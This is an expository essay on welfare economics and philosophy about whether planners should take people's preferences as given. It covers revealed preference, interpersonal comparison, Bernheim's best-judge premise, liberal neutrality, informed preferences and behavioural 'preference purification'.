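# Whether a decision-maker should take people's preferences as given

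## What it means to take preferences as given

Taking people's preferences as given means starting from what they already want, without asking how they came to want it or whether they should. Economists routinely do this when they explain behaviour. Governments and advisers often do it too when they decide what would be best for people, and many critics object to that use. Suppose a county planner has money for only one of three options: a bridge that shortens the drive to work, a park on the flood plain, or a tax rebate for residents. To choose well, she needs an objective, meaning a quantity to maximize or a ranking of outcomes to move up, and she has to decide where to get it.

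She might rely on her own view of what the county needs. The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) thought that the executive of a fully communist society would have to rely on its own valuations, much as a patriarch does in running an estate, because it would have no market prices to show what consumers and producers want. The planner could instead ask the residents what they want, or look at the tolls they pay and the weekends they spend driving to parks elsewhere, and base her objective on what she learns. This keeps her own tastes out of the decision, and it seems to spare her from having to know what is good for other people. A doctor choosing a treatment, an economist evaluating a tax reform and an AI system acting for its user all face the same choice.

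### Preference, revealed preference and utility

A preference is a person's ranking of one alternative above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that they belong to somebody and compare alternatives. The philosopher Daniel Hausman points out in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* that this comparison distinguishes preferences from desires. A resident can desire both the bridge and the park, but she cannot prefer each to the other. The planner, who can pay for only one, needs to know how she ranks them.

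Revealed preference is the practice of inferring such rankings from people's choices. On the simplest rule, a person ranks X at least as high as Y if she has ever chosen X when she could have had Y. If a driver pays a two-dollar toll to save twenty minutes, the planner infers that he ranks the twenty minutes at least as high as the two dollars. This inference needs some consistency in people's choices, so economists require that a person who picks X when Y is available never picks Y and rejects X on another occasion when both are available.

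Hausman finds five assumptions in the way economists use preferences, though economists usually list only completeness and transitivity as axioms:

- Completeness: for any two alternatives, a person either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who ranks the bridge above the park and the park above the rebate also ranks the bridge above the rebate.
- Context independence: how a person ranks two alternatives does not depend on the setting or on what else is on offer.
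- Stability: rankings stay much the same over the period that the economist is studying.
- Choice determination: people choose whatever they rank highest among the alternatives they know they can have.

The five conditions are idealisations that nobody's preferences fully meet, and how much harm it does to assume them depends on the case. Someone buying a car from a short list can probably compare every car on it and will probably not change her mind during the week she spends shopping. Someone ranking every possible future for her county is much less likely to be able to compare them all or to keep the same preferences while she does it.

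The best-known argument for transitivity is that people who lack it can lose money indefinitely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each exchange she likes. After three exchanges, a dealer can return her original stamp and leave her thirty cents poorer, then start again. As Jacobs (2016) notes in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, critics reply that a collector who sees the pattern will stop trading. Even if the argument works, it supports only consistency, and a consistent collector may still spend her savings on worthless stamps.

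When a person's ranking of a few options is complete and transitive, an economist can summarise it in a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options. In older usage "utility" meant an amount of pleasure. Here the numbers show only the order of the options, so any numbers in the right order will do. Suppose a resident, Ana, ranks the bridge first, the park second and the rebate third. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe her ranking, and 100, 2 and 1 describe it equally well. The choice between them doesn't matter until the planner adds Ana's numbers to those of her neighbour Ben, who ranks the park first, the rebate second and the bridge last.

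| | Bridge | Park | Rebate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Ana, renumbered | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| New total | 101 | 5 | 3 |

The park wins with the original numbers and the bridge wins with the new ones, although neither Ana nor Ben has changed their mind about anything.

A decision-maker can learn more by asking people about gambles, an approach that Frank Ramsey began in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took up in 1944. If Ana is indifferent between getting the park for certain and tossing a coin for the bridge or the rebate, then for her the park lies halfway between the bridge and the rebate. That rules out 100, 2 and 1, but not 300, 200 and 100, which fits her answers as well as 3, 2 and 1 and makes the bridge the winner again. Gambles show how strong Ana's preferences are relative to one another, but not relative to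 Ben's.

Robbins argued that no observation could fill this gap. If two people disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, they can ask A or watch him choose between them. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking will not help, since A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction, and a test of their bloodstreams "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". He was content to go along with the assumption, which democracies make for purposes of taxation, that people in similar circumstances are capable of equal satisfaction, but he considered it a convention or an ethical postulate rather than a finding.

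The planner can rule out one option without weighing one resident's preferences against another's. Ana and Ben both rank the park above the rebate, so she can drop the rebate. A vote between the bridge and the park would end in a tie. She could convert each preference into money, as cost-benefit analysts do, but then residents with more to spend tend to count for more. However she breaks the tie, she relies on a judgement about how to weigh people against one another, which she can't get from the rankings she collected.

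### Four things "given" can mean

Even where everybody agrees, the word "given" covers several claims that are easy to confuse. A planner who takes preferences as given may mean that they are fixed, that they are beyond criticism, that she can infer them from people's choices, or that satisfying them is what is good for the people who have them. Predicting behaviour requires only fairly weak versions of these claims, while doing the best for people requires much stronger ones.

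Taking preferences as given can mean treating them as fixed. An engineer forecasting next year's traffic only needs to assume that drivers' preferences won't change before then. A planner choosing between a bridge and a park is deciding on something that will last for decades, and the project itself may change what people want. Families who move across the river because of the bridge may come to value a short drive more than they do now, and a park may lead more people to care about parks. If so, the planner's objective depends partly on which project she picks.

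The scientist abstains from criticising preferences. According to Robbins, the social sciences ask whether people make value judgements and whether these help to cause what happens, and they leave it to philosophy to ask whether the judgements are correct. He imagined a community of pleasure-seekers whom a preacher converts to asceticism. The rent of vineyards falls, the rent of quarries that supply stone for churches rises, and the economist explains both changes without taking a side. The planner cannot abstain in this way. If she counts every preference she finds, including one resident's wish to keep certain neighbours out of the park, she has decided that every preference deserves to count, and if she leaves that wish out, she has criticised it.

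Inferring preferences from choices is useful to both the forecaster and the planner, but errors affect them differently. Suppose drivers overestimate how much time the toll road saves. The traffic forecast may be no less accurate, because drivers will probably make the same mistake next year. But a planner who treats the toll as the value of twenty minutes includes the mistake in her objective, and may build a bridge because of it. Jacobs lists the assumption that people see their situation correctly among the limits of revealed preference. Another limit is that choices reveal nothing about options people have never had, such as a park that does not exist yet.

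A forecaster does not need to assume that satisfying preferences is good for people, but a planner whose sole aim is to satisfy them in order to make people better off needs that assumption. In Hausman's account of the textbook view, a single preference ranking serves both purposes. In positive economics, which explains and predicts, the ranking determines what a person chooses, and in normative economics, which evaluates policies, the aim is to move people as far up the same ranking as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on whether one ranking can do both, because people also choose on the basis of moral maxims and traditions, which may have little to do with their own welfare. James Fanciullo argues in *On Sense and Preference* that the problem comes from the word "preference" itself, which has two senses, one tied closely to choice and the other to welfare, and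 that welfare economists have failed to keep them apart.

Even if all four claims were true, they would not settle what a decision-maker ought to do. Robbins wrote that even if economists could measure satisfaction across people and show that a policy increased the total, it would not follow that anyone ought to carry the policy out. That depends on whether society has an obligation to increase satisfaction, which economics cannot settle.

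### How economists came to take preferences as given

For much of the nineteenth century, economists had little need to take preferences as given. They generally supposed that people pursue pleasure, and that a person prefers X to Y because X yields more of it. Around 1900, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that since nobody could accurately measure pleasure, economists should study only the order in which people rank things. Preference replaced pleasure as the basic notion, and utility became a way of putting numbers on preferences.

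The American economist Frank Knight (1922) argued in *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation* that if human wants really are ultimate data, then ethics as philosophers had conceived it has no subject left, and economics must take its place. Robbins's essay came ten years later and became the standard statement of the economist's neutrality. Economics "takes the ends as given in scales of relative valuation", he wrote, and why people value what they do is a question for psychologists or perhaps physiologists. He insisted that nothing about policy followed from this. A market in equilibrium may satisfy demand as fully as circumstances allow, but that does not make it desirable.

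This left little room for economists who wanted to give advice. In the late 1930s, a school that became known as the new welfare economics took seriously Robbins's objection to comparing different people's satisfaction, and set out to judge policies using only people's own rankings. Yet his separation of economics from ethics clashed with the school's basic assumptions, as the historian and philosopher of economics Philippe Mongin (2018) shows. Judging policies without comparing people's satisfaction still relies on the value judgement that each person's preferences should count.

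Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938, when he proposed to "start anew" and define preferences in terms of choice, with no reference to states of mind. According to Econlib's biography *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off. If she can still afford her old basket of goods and picks a different one, she reveals that she ranks the new basket at least as high, so the change has not made her worse off. The last step assumes that what she ranks higher is better for her, which cannot be established by observing her shopping. Most economists did not follow Samuelson in giving up mental states, but his method spread, and in the standard history that Wade Hands recounts, it became a separate stage in consumer theory during the 1950s.

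Milton Friedman gave a more modest reason for leaving preferences alone. In a passage that Jacobs quotes, he describes a "division of labor" in which psychologists study how people form their wants and economists work out what follows from them. On this view, economists can treat wants as fixed without assuming that they never change or that they are sound.

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, made a bolder claim, that tastes hardly change and hardly differ from one person to the next. Their Latin title is the old maxim that there is no disputing about tastes. On the usual reading, they wrote, tastes are "the unchallengeable axioms of a man's behavior". Others may criticise him for satisfying his desires inefficiently, and may punish him if his taste is for arson, but they cannot argue him out of his tastes. Stigler and Becker preferred to read the maxim as saying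 that one does not argue about tastes for the same reason that one does not argue about the Rocky Mountains. When behaviour changes, the economist should look for a change in prices or incomes, broadly understood. For example, a man who hears a lot of good music comes to want more of it. In their account, his taste has not changed. He has become a more skilled listener, so each further hour yields more appreciation, which in effect lowers the price of appreciation for him.

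Stigler and Becker defended this approach by its results, arguing that economists who assume stable tastes keep looking for explanations where others give up. Jacobs replies that stability is then partly a matter of definition, since a complicated enough set of fixed preferences can fit any series of choices. A more serious problem for a planner is that the success of these explanations is no evidence that satisfying a person's preferences makes his life better. Stigler and Becker write that if a person uses heroin while accurately foreseeing the harm, his utility is higher than it would be if someone prevented him. Within their model this is close to a tautology, because utility only measures how high an outcome stands in the ranking that governs his choices. It is a reason to let him continue only if the outcomes he ranks higher mean a better life for him.

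Alexander Rosenberg (1985), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, describes tastes as intractable yet indispensable for predicting what people do and judging what would be best. Writers have taken four broad positions on what a decision-maker should do about preferences. The first is to defer to preferences as they stand, on the ground that nobody is better placed than people themselves to say what they should have. The second is to satisfy the preferences people would hold with accurate information and careful judgement. Its recent defenders include Roberto Fumagalli, in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. The third, held by some philosophers, is that preferences should be judged by what is good, so even a fully informed person who reasons without error can want the wrong things. The fourth is to stop trying to maximise preference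 satisfaction and instead protect people's freedom to choose for themselves and to argue in public about what they want.

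## The case for deferring to people's preferences as they stand

Welfare economics is the branch of economics that evaluates policies by how well off they leave people, and in its standard form it defers to people's preferences. The American economist Douglas Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, states the assumptions behind this practice as three premises:

- Best judge: "Each of us is the best judge of our own well-being."
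- Stable preferences: coherent, stable preferences govern people's judgements.
- Self-benefit: people's preferences guide their choices, and "when we choose, we seek to benefit ourselves".

Bernheim gives the example of a policy that will lead a woman called Norma to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. If Norma is the best judge of her own well-being, economists can tell whether the policy makes her better off by finding out which lunch she thinks is better for her. If her preferences are stable, she has a settled view for them to discover, and if she chooses so as to benefit herself, her choices show what it is. This turns a question of value into a question of fact, which is whether Norma would choose the salad over the sandwich. If she would, economists can conclude that she is better off with the salad without having to judge what makes a lunch good.

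Deferring to people's preferences is appealing partly because it restrains the economist. Bernheim complains that many of his colleagues think normative questions have no right or wrong answers, and that this belief excuses a lack of rigour. If two economists disagree about salads but accept the premises, they can still agree on how to find out whether Norma gains from eating one. Bernheim accepts that philosophers have disputed the premises and that the resulting idea of welfare may fall short of a philosophical ideal. He thinks it is good enough for practical purposes if it captures important aspects of well-being and economists can apply it. However, he does not defend all three premises as they stand, and his revised framework defers only to choices that people make with a correct understanding of their options.

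### Why people might be the best judges of their own well-being

Bernheim gives two grounds for the best-judge premise. The first, from classical liberalism, is that Norma's views about her life take priority because it is her life. The second, which he traces to Descartes, is that experience is private. Norma knows how she feels after eating a salad, and others can only make an educated guess. He concludes that there is a strong presumption in favour of deferring to her judgement.

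The two grounds support different conclusions. Privacy means that Norma knows better than anyone else how a lunch feels to her, but not whether the lettuce carries salmonella, and her advantage is smaller for foods she has never tried. This knowledge covers all of her well-being only if well-being consists in how her life feels to her.

The argument that it is Norma's life is about her authority to decide. A homeowner has the right to paint her house any colour she likes, even if the colour is a bad choice. If Norma has that kind of authority over her lunch, the natural conclusion is that other people should let her choose it. A planner who works out what residents would prefer and then builds it for them is not letting them choose.

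Calling Norma a good judge of her own well-being also implies that there is something for her to get right, and that her preference is evidence of what is good for her. Someone who holds the preference-satisfaction theory can't rely on this argument, because on that theory well-being consists in getting what one prefers, and Norma's preferences therefore determine what is good for her rather than being evidence of it. Even the best available judge is sometimes wrong, so a planner who defers to residents because they usually know best has a reason to stop deferring when she knows that they have made a particular mistake.

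Bernheim describes such a mistake. Norma has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier, but misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, so she picks the yellow box and ends up with the fruit she likes least. A friend who knew what was in the boxes would choose better for her by handing her the red one.

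To limit such exceptions, Bernheim distinguishes direct judgements, about what a person wants for its own sake, from indirect judgements, about how to get it. Norma is wrong about the boxes, which she doesn't care about in themselves, but there is nothing wrong with her ranking of the fruit. He argues that behavioural economics, which studies how people's choices depart from the textbook model, casts doubt only on indirect judgements. If Norma knows what apples and pears are like and prefers apples, an analyst who would rank them differently just has another view of a good life, and no objective basis for treating that view as superior. Philosophers who think there are facts about what makes a life good would dispute this last claim, which no experiment on choice could establish.

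The distinction also leaves deference more open to objection than it first seems. If Norma wants fruit only to feel satisfied, then the fruit is a means, and almost every choice an economist can observe involves an indirect judgement. Bernheim concedes that if human reasoning were bad enough to spoil all such judgements, the best-judge premise would be useless and some form of paternalism unavoidable. He replies that the research generally finds problems only in limited areas. This is plausible for someone buying a familiar fruit, but it has to be shown separately for someone choosing a pension, who may choose only once and not learn for thirty years how it turned out.

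A further difficulty is that choices are only one kind of evidence about well-being. Daniel Hausman treats them as evidence when people have true beliefs about their options, can competently judge what is good for them, and are trying to benefit themselves. The philosopher Gil Hersch argues in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* that similar conditions would justify relying on other measures, such as surveys of how happy people are. The measures sometimes give conflicting results. Richard Easterlin claimed in 1974 that income and happiness diverge, which other economists dispute. If he was right, a government that looks at how hard people work for a raise may choose a different policy from one that asks them how they feel. The best-judge argument doesn't give choices priority, since the privacy of experience is as good a reason to ask Norma how she feels as to watch what she buys.

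### Paternalism, equal standing and neutrality

The political arguments for deference do not depend on people being good judges of what is good for them. One is that overriding preferences risks paternalism, meaning interference with people for their own good. An official who sets aside what people want has to rely on something else, most obviously her own view of how they should live. Hersch notes that reasonable people disagree about what well-being is, so policy-makers who adopted one theory of it would impose their view of the good life on everyone else, which liberal democracies normally try to avoid.

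This is a strong argument against taking away Norma's sandwich. It applies less well to the bridge and the park, because whatever the planner builds, some residents will get something they did not choose. She has good reason not to build a park in order to improve people's characters, but it doesn't follow that she should build whatever satisfies the most preferences. Telling Norma what is in the yellow box is also not paternalistic in the sense that people fear.

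Another argument appeals to the equal standing of citizens. In *Preferences in their Place*, James Lenman (2000) describes the view that democratic governments should serve their citizens' interests and values, largely as the citizens themselves understand them. On this view, governments should also give each citizen's preferences equal weight, so that a professor's preferences count for no more than a bus driver's.

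In practice, deference often fails to deliver this equality, because cost-benefit analysis tends to favour people with more to spend. In *What is the General Welfare?*, the economist Charles Manski (2025) discusses a review of criminal-justice policy by Domínguez-Rivera and Raphael, who observe that such an analysis would recommend moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one. They still favour it as a main input to policy, because the winners could in principle compensate the losers, and they suggest that governments consider fairness separately. Manski objects that they don't explain how to combine the two. Equal standing is therefore a poor reason for deferring to preferences as cost-benefit analysts measure them.

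The argument from liberal neutrality is more ambitious. Liberals generally hold that the state should not take sides between religions. Moral values, the argument goes, are as deeply contested as religious ones, so the state should not take sides between those either. It can only treat everyone's values as preferences and satisfy them as far as possible, whatever they are. If one resident wants the flood plain left wild because she believes nature is sacred, and another because he likes to fish there, the planner counts both preferences in the same way. Lenman stresses that this argument is about what makes a policy legitimate. It therefore does not depend on moral subjectivism, the view that value judgements reflect the attitudes of those who make them. Some people offer subjectivism as a separate reason for deference.

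Lenman replies that most defenders of neutrality do not understand it this way. He draws on the best known of them, the American philosopher John Rawls, who wanted the state to be neutral between "comprehensive doctrines", which are broad religious or philosophical views of what is good. Utilitarianism is one of these doctrines. It holds that the best policy is the one that produces the most total welfare, which here means satisfied preferences. A government that maximises preference satisfaction therefore favours one doctrine over the others. The resident who thinks nature is sacred does not see her conviction as one more preference to be traded against shorter drives to work, so when the planner treats it as one, the planner has already rejected what the resident believes.

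Rawls's own solution was to let public argument draw on a few moral ideas, such as freedom and equality, that people with very different doctrines can share. He called this agreement an overlapping consensus. He also gave the right priority over the good, so that principles of justice limit what the state may do in pursuit of any goal. A utilitarian can't accept that priority. For her, neutrality is at most a useful policy, which she would have to abandon whenever favouring one way of life produced more satisfaction overall.

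The reply shows that neutrality does not require a government to maximise preference satisfaction, but it leaves preferences some weight. Lenman reports a suggestion by the philosopher Donald Hubin that the moral relevance of cost-benefit information could be part of an overlapping consensus, since most moral outlooks give some importance to the welfare that such studies try to measure. The studies would then be one input into a decision. Hubin compares them to majority voting, which suits only some decisions and which no sensible person regards as the measure of whether a policy is right. He also speculates that people may be willing to pay to live in a society that does not settle certain questions by cost-benefit analysis, in which case using the method for those questions could fail a cost-benefit test.

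### Actual preferences and the economist's authority

Some economists defend deference as a limit on their own profession. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, a response to colleagues who wanted to bring psychology and brain research into economics, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) argue that standard economics does not aim to evaluate or improve people's objectives. It studies how institutions such as markets mediate between people with different objectives, and for that purpose it can take those objectives as given. The economics writer Noah Smith (2015), in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on*, quotes a passage in which Gul and Pesendorfer contrast taking preferences as given with "social activism".

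Gul and Pesendorfer make a good case for modesty in economics, but their argument is little help to a planner who wants to make residents better off. They accept that economics can't determine whether a person chose something to be happy, out of duty or on impulse, and a choice made out of duty or on impulse may not benefit the person who makes it.

Manski describes welfare economics as largely "personalist", meaning that it judges the state of a society only by the welfare of its members. He argues that moral philosophers since ancient Greece have mostly done the opposite, assuming the authority to say what the general welfare is whether or not the members of society agree. He also finds their advice hard to use, because they often put principles such as justice ahead of good consequences but seldom explain which principle should give way when two conflict.

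In an October 2025 revision of *What is the general Welfare?*, Manski sets out the personalist idea formally. Let z be a possible state of society and u₁(z), u₂(z) and so on the utility that each member assigns to it. A personalist planner ranks states by a function W(u₁(z), u₂(z), …) that depends only on those utilities. Economists generally assume that W rises when one person's utility rises and nobody else's changes. Amartya Sen, who called this approach "welfarism", considered it "very restrictive". Manski is puzzled by the complaint, because the concept of utility puts no limit on what people can care about. A member of society may care about justice, future generations or other species, and these concerns can affect how she ranks states. A philosopher's principles can still count in the planner's ranking if some member of society holds them.

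Such a broad notion of preference also includes the preferences of people who want others to do badly. Manski acknowledges that some people favour discrimination or want to increase certain inequalities. Economists usually avoid the problem by counting only people's preferences about their own circumstances. Manski quotes Marc Fleurbaey's explanation that they ignore altruism and jealousy so that a person's share does not depend on how much goodwill or malice others feel. This reason is sensible, but it is a moral principle about which preferences deserve to count. A planner can't derive it by deferring to residents, since some of them may reject it.

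Manski complains that economists have not been personalist enough. In the theory of optimal income tax that James Mirrlees began in 1971, researchers typically assume that everyone has the same preferences about consumption and leisure, and they choose those preferences largely for mathematical convenience. Climate economists have to choose a discount rate, which determines how much weight future costs and benefits get. Nicholas Stern used a low rate and recommended fast, deep cuts in emissions, while William Nordhaus used a higher one and recommended slower, moderate cuts. Economists can't survey people who have not been born. They could ask people now alive how much weight the future should get, but Manski says they don't. Because the researcher chooses the rate, a planner who says she is deferring to people's preferences on a long-lived project may be deferring to an economist's judgment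 instead.

Manski also proves a result that makes trouble for anyone who reads preferences off choices. In its simplest form, a person's utility is the sum of two parts:

u = s(c) + d(D)

Here c is what she chooses for herself and D is how choices and opportunities are distributed across the population. In a large population, her own choice has no noticeable effect on D, so however much she cares about equality, she makes s as high as possible, just as a purely self-centred person would. If she became the planner, she could change D, and she might give up some of her own prosperity to make society more equal. No one could learn this from tolls or shopping receipts. Manski therefore calls for research into people's preferences about society. Planners can still defer to residents' preferences, but a planner who wants to defer to everything residents care about will have to ask them.

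### Deferring to values about one's own life

The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius defend a more selective kind of deference, which they call pragmatic subjectivism. They think policies that aim to improve people's lives should promote "personal welfare values", the things people value as part of their own lives going well. A policy should promote pleasure for someone who thinks a good life is a pleasant one, and excellence for someone who thinks it consists in excelling at something. Their reason is respect for persons. As Hersch explains, they hold that officials must be able to justify such a policy from the point of view of the people it is supposed to benefit.

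Haybron and Tiberius's view differs from ordinary deference to preferences in two ways. First, it relies on people's values, which are more robust than their preferences. Suppose Ana buys cigarettes every morning but cares far more about staying healthy. A planner who relies on her purchases would count the cigarettes as a benefit to her, while one who follows Haybron and Tiberius would count her health. Second, they exclude values unrelated to a person's own welfare, so fulfilling a resident's wish to keep certain neighbours out of the park would not count as a benefit to her.

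Haybron and Tiberius call their subjectivism "pragmatic" because they take no position on what well-being is. They admit that their approach will sometimes promote things that are not good for people. But experts can also be wrong about what well-being is, and Haybron and Tiberius think people's own values tend not to be radically mistaken.

Hersch considers pragmatic subjectivism the most promising attempt to make policy without a theory of well-being, but argues that it fails. It requires officials to separate a person's personal welfare values from their other values, and he doubts that officials can do this without such a theory. When a father values his daughter's success, for instance, it is unclear whether her success is part of his own welfare. Haybron and Tiberius treat this as a practical question for another occasion, since the most important values, such as health, enjoyment and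 freedom from suffering, are easy to classify. Hersch answers that every major theory of well-being already recommends promoting those. He argues that pragmatic subjectivism would be useful where the theories disagree, which is where values are hardest to classify.

Hersch also asks how anyone could know that people are seldom radically mistaken. Some people, for example, value avoiding medical treatment. To judge whether they are wrong, an official needs a standard of what is good for them, and if she assumes that they can't be wrong, she has adopted a subjective theory of well-being after all. Hersch proposes a compromise that takes one condition from each of three families of theory. For policy purposes, something contributes to a person's well-being if she experiences it, she endorses it, and it is really happening. He claims only that people with different theories could agree to use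 this standard, not that it is the truth about well-being.

Haybron and Tiberius answer the question about mistakes better than the one about classification. If the reason for following people's values is respect, officials need not show that those values are usually correct. They can say that a patient who refuses treatment is entitled not to have someone else's idea of a good life govern her own. But an official who has to compare spending on the daughter's education with a new clinic needs to know whether that spending benefits her father, and can't work that out from the principle of respect.

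## The case for correcting preferences before satisfying them

A friend who hands Norma the red box overrides her choice to give her the fruit she likes better. Some economists and philosophers would make this a general policy. A planner would work out what people would prefer if they were not making mistakes, then satisfy those preferences. The planner would still take her objective from the people she serves, so she could hope to avoid building a bridge just because drivers misjudge the time it saves, or a park just because she thinks parks improve people. Whether she can avoid both depends on whether she can recognise a mistake without relying on her own view of how people should live.

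### Actual, informed and ideal preferences

Fumagalli sorts preference-satisfaction theories by the preferences they count. Actual preferences are the ones people happen to have when they choose. Informed preferences, which he associates with the philosopher James Griffin, are those that people can form with accurate information and careful judgement. Ideal preferences are those they would have with complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning. The economist John Harsanyi described them as the preferences of someone who had "all the relevant factual information" and was in the best state of mind for choosing rationally. (He also wanted to exclude antisocial preferences, which is a moral filter and not a correction of errors.)

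One reason someone might give up on actual preferences is that they can rest on ignorance. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), the philosopher David Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would make her unhappy as a couple. He also imagines having no desire for pineapple, although he would love it if he tried it. If only actual preferences count, the marriage is good for the woman and the pineapple has no value for him.

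Theories of informed and ideal preferences both require a person's preferences to rest on accurate information and to be consistent with one another, for example by being transitive. The standard for ideal preferences is stricter. A patient has an informed preference about an operation if she knows the main risks and has thought about them. To have an ideal preference, she would also have to know what every possible recovery would be like. Fumagalli defends only the informed-preference theory, and he allows the amount of information required to vary with the person and the choice.

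A hypothetical, better-informed self can have preferences that are no guide to what the actual person needs. Johanna Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, notes that if she already knew everything that is publicly available, she might have no further desire to read, yet reading may still do her good now. The usual remedy, which the philosopher Peter Railton proposed, is to ask what the informed self would want for the actual, uninformed one. The informed self may have no desire to read but can still see why the uninformed self would want to.

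### Inconsistent choices and the search for a mistake

Most economists who want to correct preferences start from experiments in which people choose differently for no apparent reason. In 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler randomly assigned students to groups. They gave each student in one group a coffee mug and asked whether she would sell it at each of a range of prices. Students in another group chose between a mug and each of the same amounts of money. Both groups therefore had the same options, to leave with a mug or with money. Yet the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. The usual explanation is that people feel a loss more than an equal gain, and that sellers think about losing a mug while choosers think about gaining one.

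Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, agree that this is a poor reason to value a mug at more than twice as much, but point out that this doesn't settle whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They offered workers a free snack, to be delivered a week later, from a menu that included apples and Mars bars. Some workers chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier, and the researchers also varied the delivery time. For any given delivery time, workers who chose late in the afternoon were more likely to pick something unhealthy. The workers knew the snacks and knew that hunger comes and goes during the day, so being hungry when ordering seems a bad reason to order a different snack for next week. Again,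 the inconsistency doesn't show whether the apple or the Mars bar was the better choice.

Complex energy tariffs are different because, in some retail markets, competing suppliers sell exactly the same gas or electricity. Customers often fail to choose the supplier that would charge them least. Since people would rather pay less for the same thing, a planner can rank the tariffs by what each would cost a household, and call it a mistake to choose a more expensive one, without knowing anything else about the customer. Infante and colleagues point out that there is no comparable way to rank owning a mug against having the money, or an apple against a Mars bar.

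### How economists purify preferences

Preference purification is Hausman's name for a method that many behavioural economists use in such cases. It goes roughly like this:

1. Find choices that conflict even though the options are the same, such as the workers' snack orders.
2. Identify a psychological cause that has no bearing on the person's interests, such as being hungry when ordering, and treat its effect as an error.
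3. Work out what the person would have chosen without the error.
4. Judge policies by how well they satisfy these reconstructed preferences, which economists call latent preferences.

Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the approach in their book *Nudge*. They blame bad decisions on limited attention, information, cognitive ability and self-control, and say they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". This makes purification attractive to people who dislike paternalism. Someone who purifies preferences claims to overrule only mistakes, whereas a parent who keeps chocolate from a two-year-old overrules a real desire that makes perfect sense to the child.

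Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker developed a mathematical method for correcting preferences, meant for professionals who decide on behalf of clients. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, who earlier answered survey questions about gambles with her health. Her answers conflict with expected utility theory, which says that a rational person values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding these up. The doctor fits cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people actually choose, to her answers. The model has one term for how she distorts probabilities and another for the extra weight she gives to losses. He then resets both terms to the values that expected utility theory implies, and uses the corrected model to choose for her.

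The mug experiment can show what such a correction assumes. The two valuations came from different students, but suppose that a single person gave both. Say that a mug is worth v dollars to her when she thinks about gaining it, and k times as much when she thinks about losing it:

v = 3.12 and kv = 7.12, so k ≈ 2.28

An economist who regards k as a bias sets it to 1 and concludes that the mug is really worth $3.12 to its owner. The arithmetic doesn't show that k is a bias. The economist has decided not to count the fact that people mind parting with their things. If that feeling counts, $7.12 may be a fair measure of what the mug is worth to its owner.

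Expected utility theory is itself a disputed standard. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the same answers when he first saw the problem, although they violate his own axioms. He then redescribed the gambles as a lottery with a hundred tickets.

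| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in gamble 1 as in gamble 2, and the same in gamble 3 as in gamble 4. Savage concluded that those tickets were irrelevant and that anyone who prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 should also prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4. He changed his answer accordingly, though he could also have become consistent by preferring gambles 2 and 4. Someone who studies the table and still wants both the certainty of gamble 1 and the larger prize of gamble 4 has not overlooked anything. If a doctor corrects that person's answers anyway, the doctor is applying a theory that the person rejects.

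### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that purification presupposes an odd picture of human beings. If errors merely hide a person's consistent preferences, she must have some process of reasoning that can produce those preferences. They call the supposed source of this reasoning the inner rational agent. In this picture, the agent sits inside a psychological shell that gives it poor information and carries out its decisions badly. Behavioural economists have studied the shell in detail but have no psychological theory of the agent. Kahneman had already warned in 1996 that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do.

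Some economists might identify the inner agent with what psychologists call slow, reflective thinking, as opposed to fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues doubt this will work. Reflective thinking evolved later, and Kahneman describes the automatic system as activating it for difficult problems. Neither point is a reason to expect reflective thinking to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

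They also argue that flawless reasoning would not be enough. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control but the feelings of an ordinary man called Joe. Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner knows exactly what each would do for his health and how much he would enjoy it, but he may still have no answer to how much enjoyment a given gain in health is worth. If so, he has no overall ranking of cake and fruit, and he can follow his inclination to take the more prominent one without violating any principle of reasoning. His choices would then depend on the display, as Joe's do.

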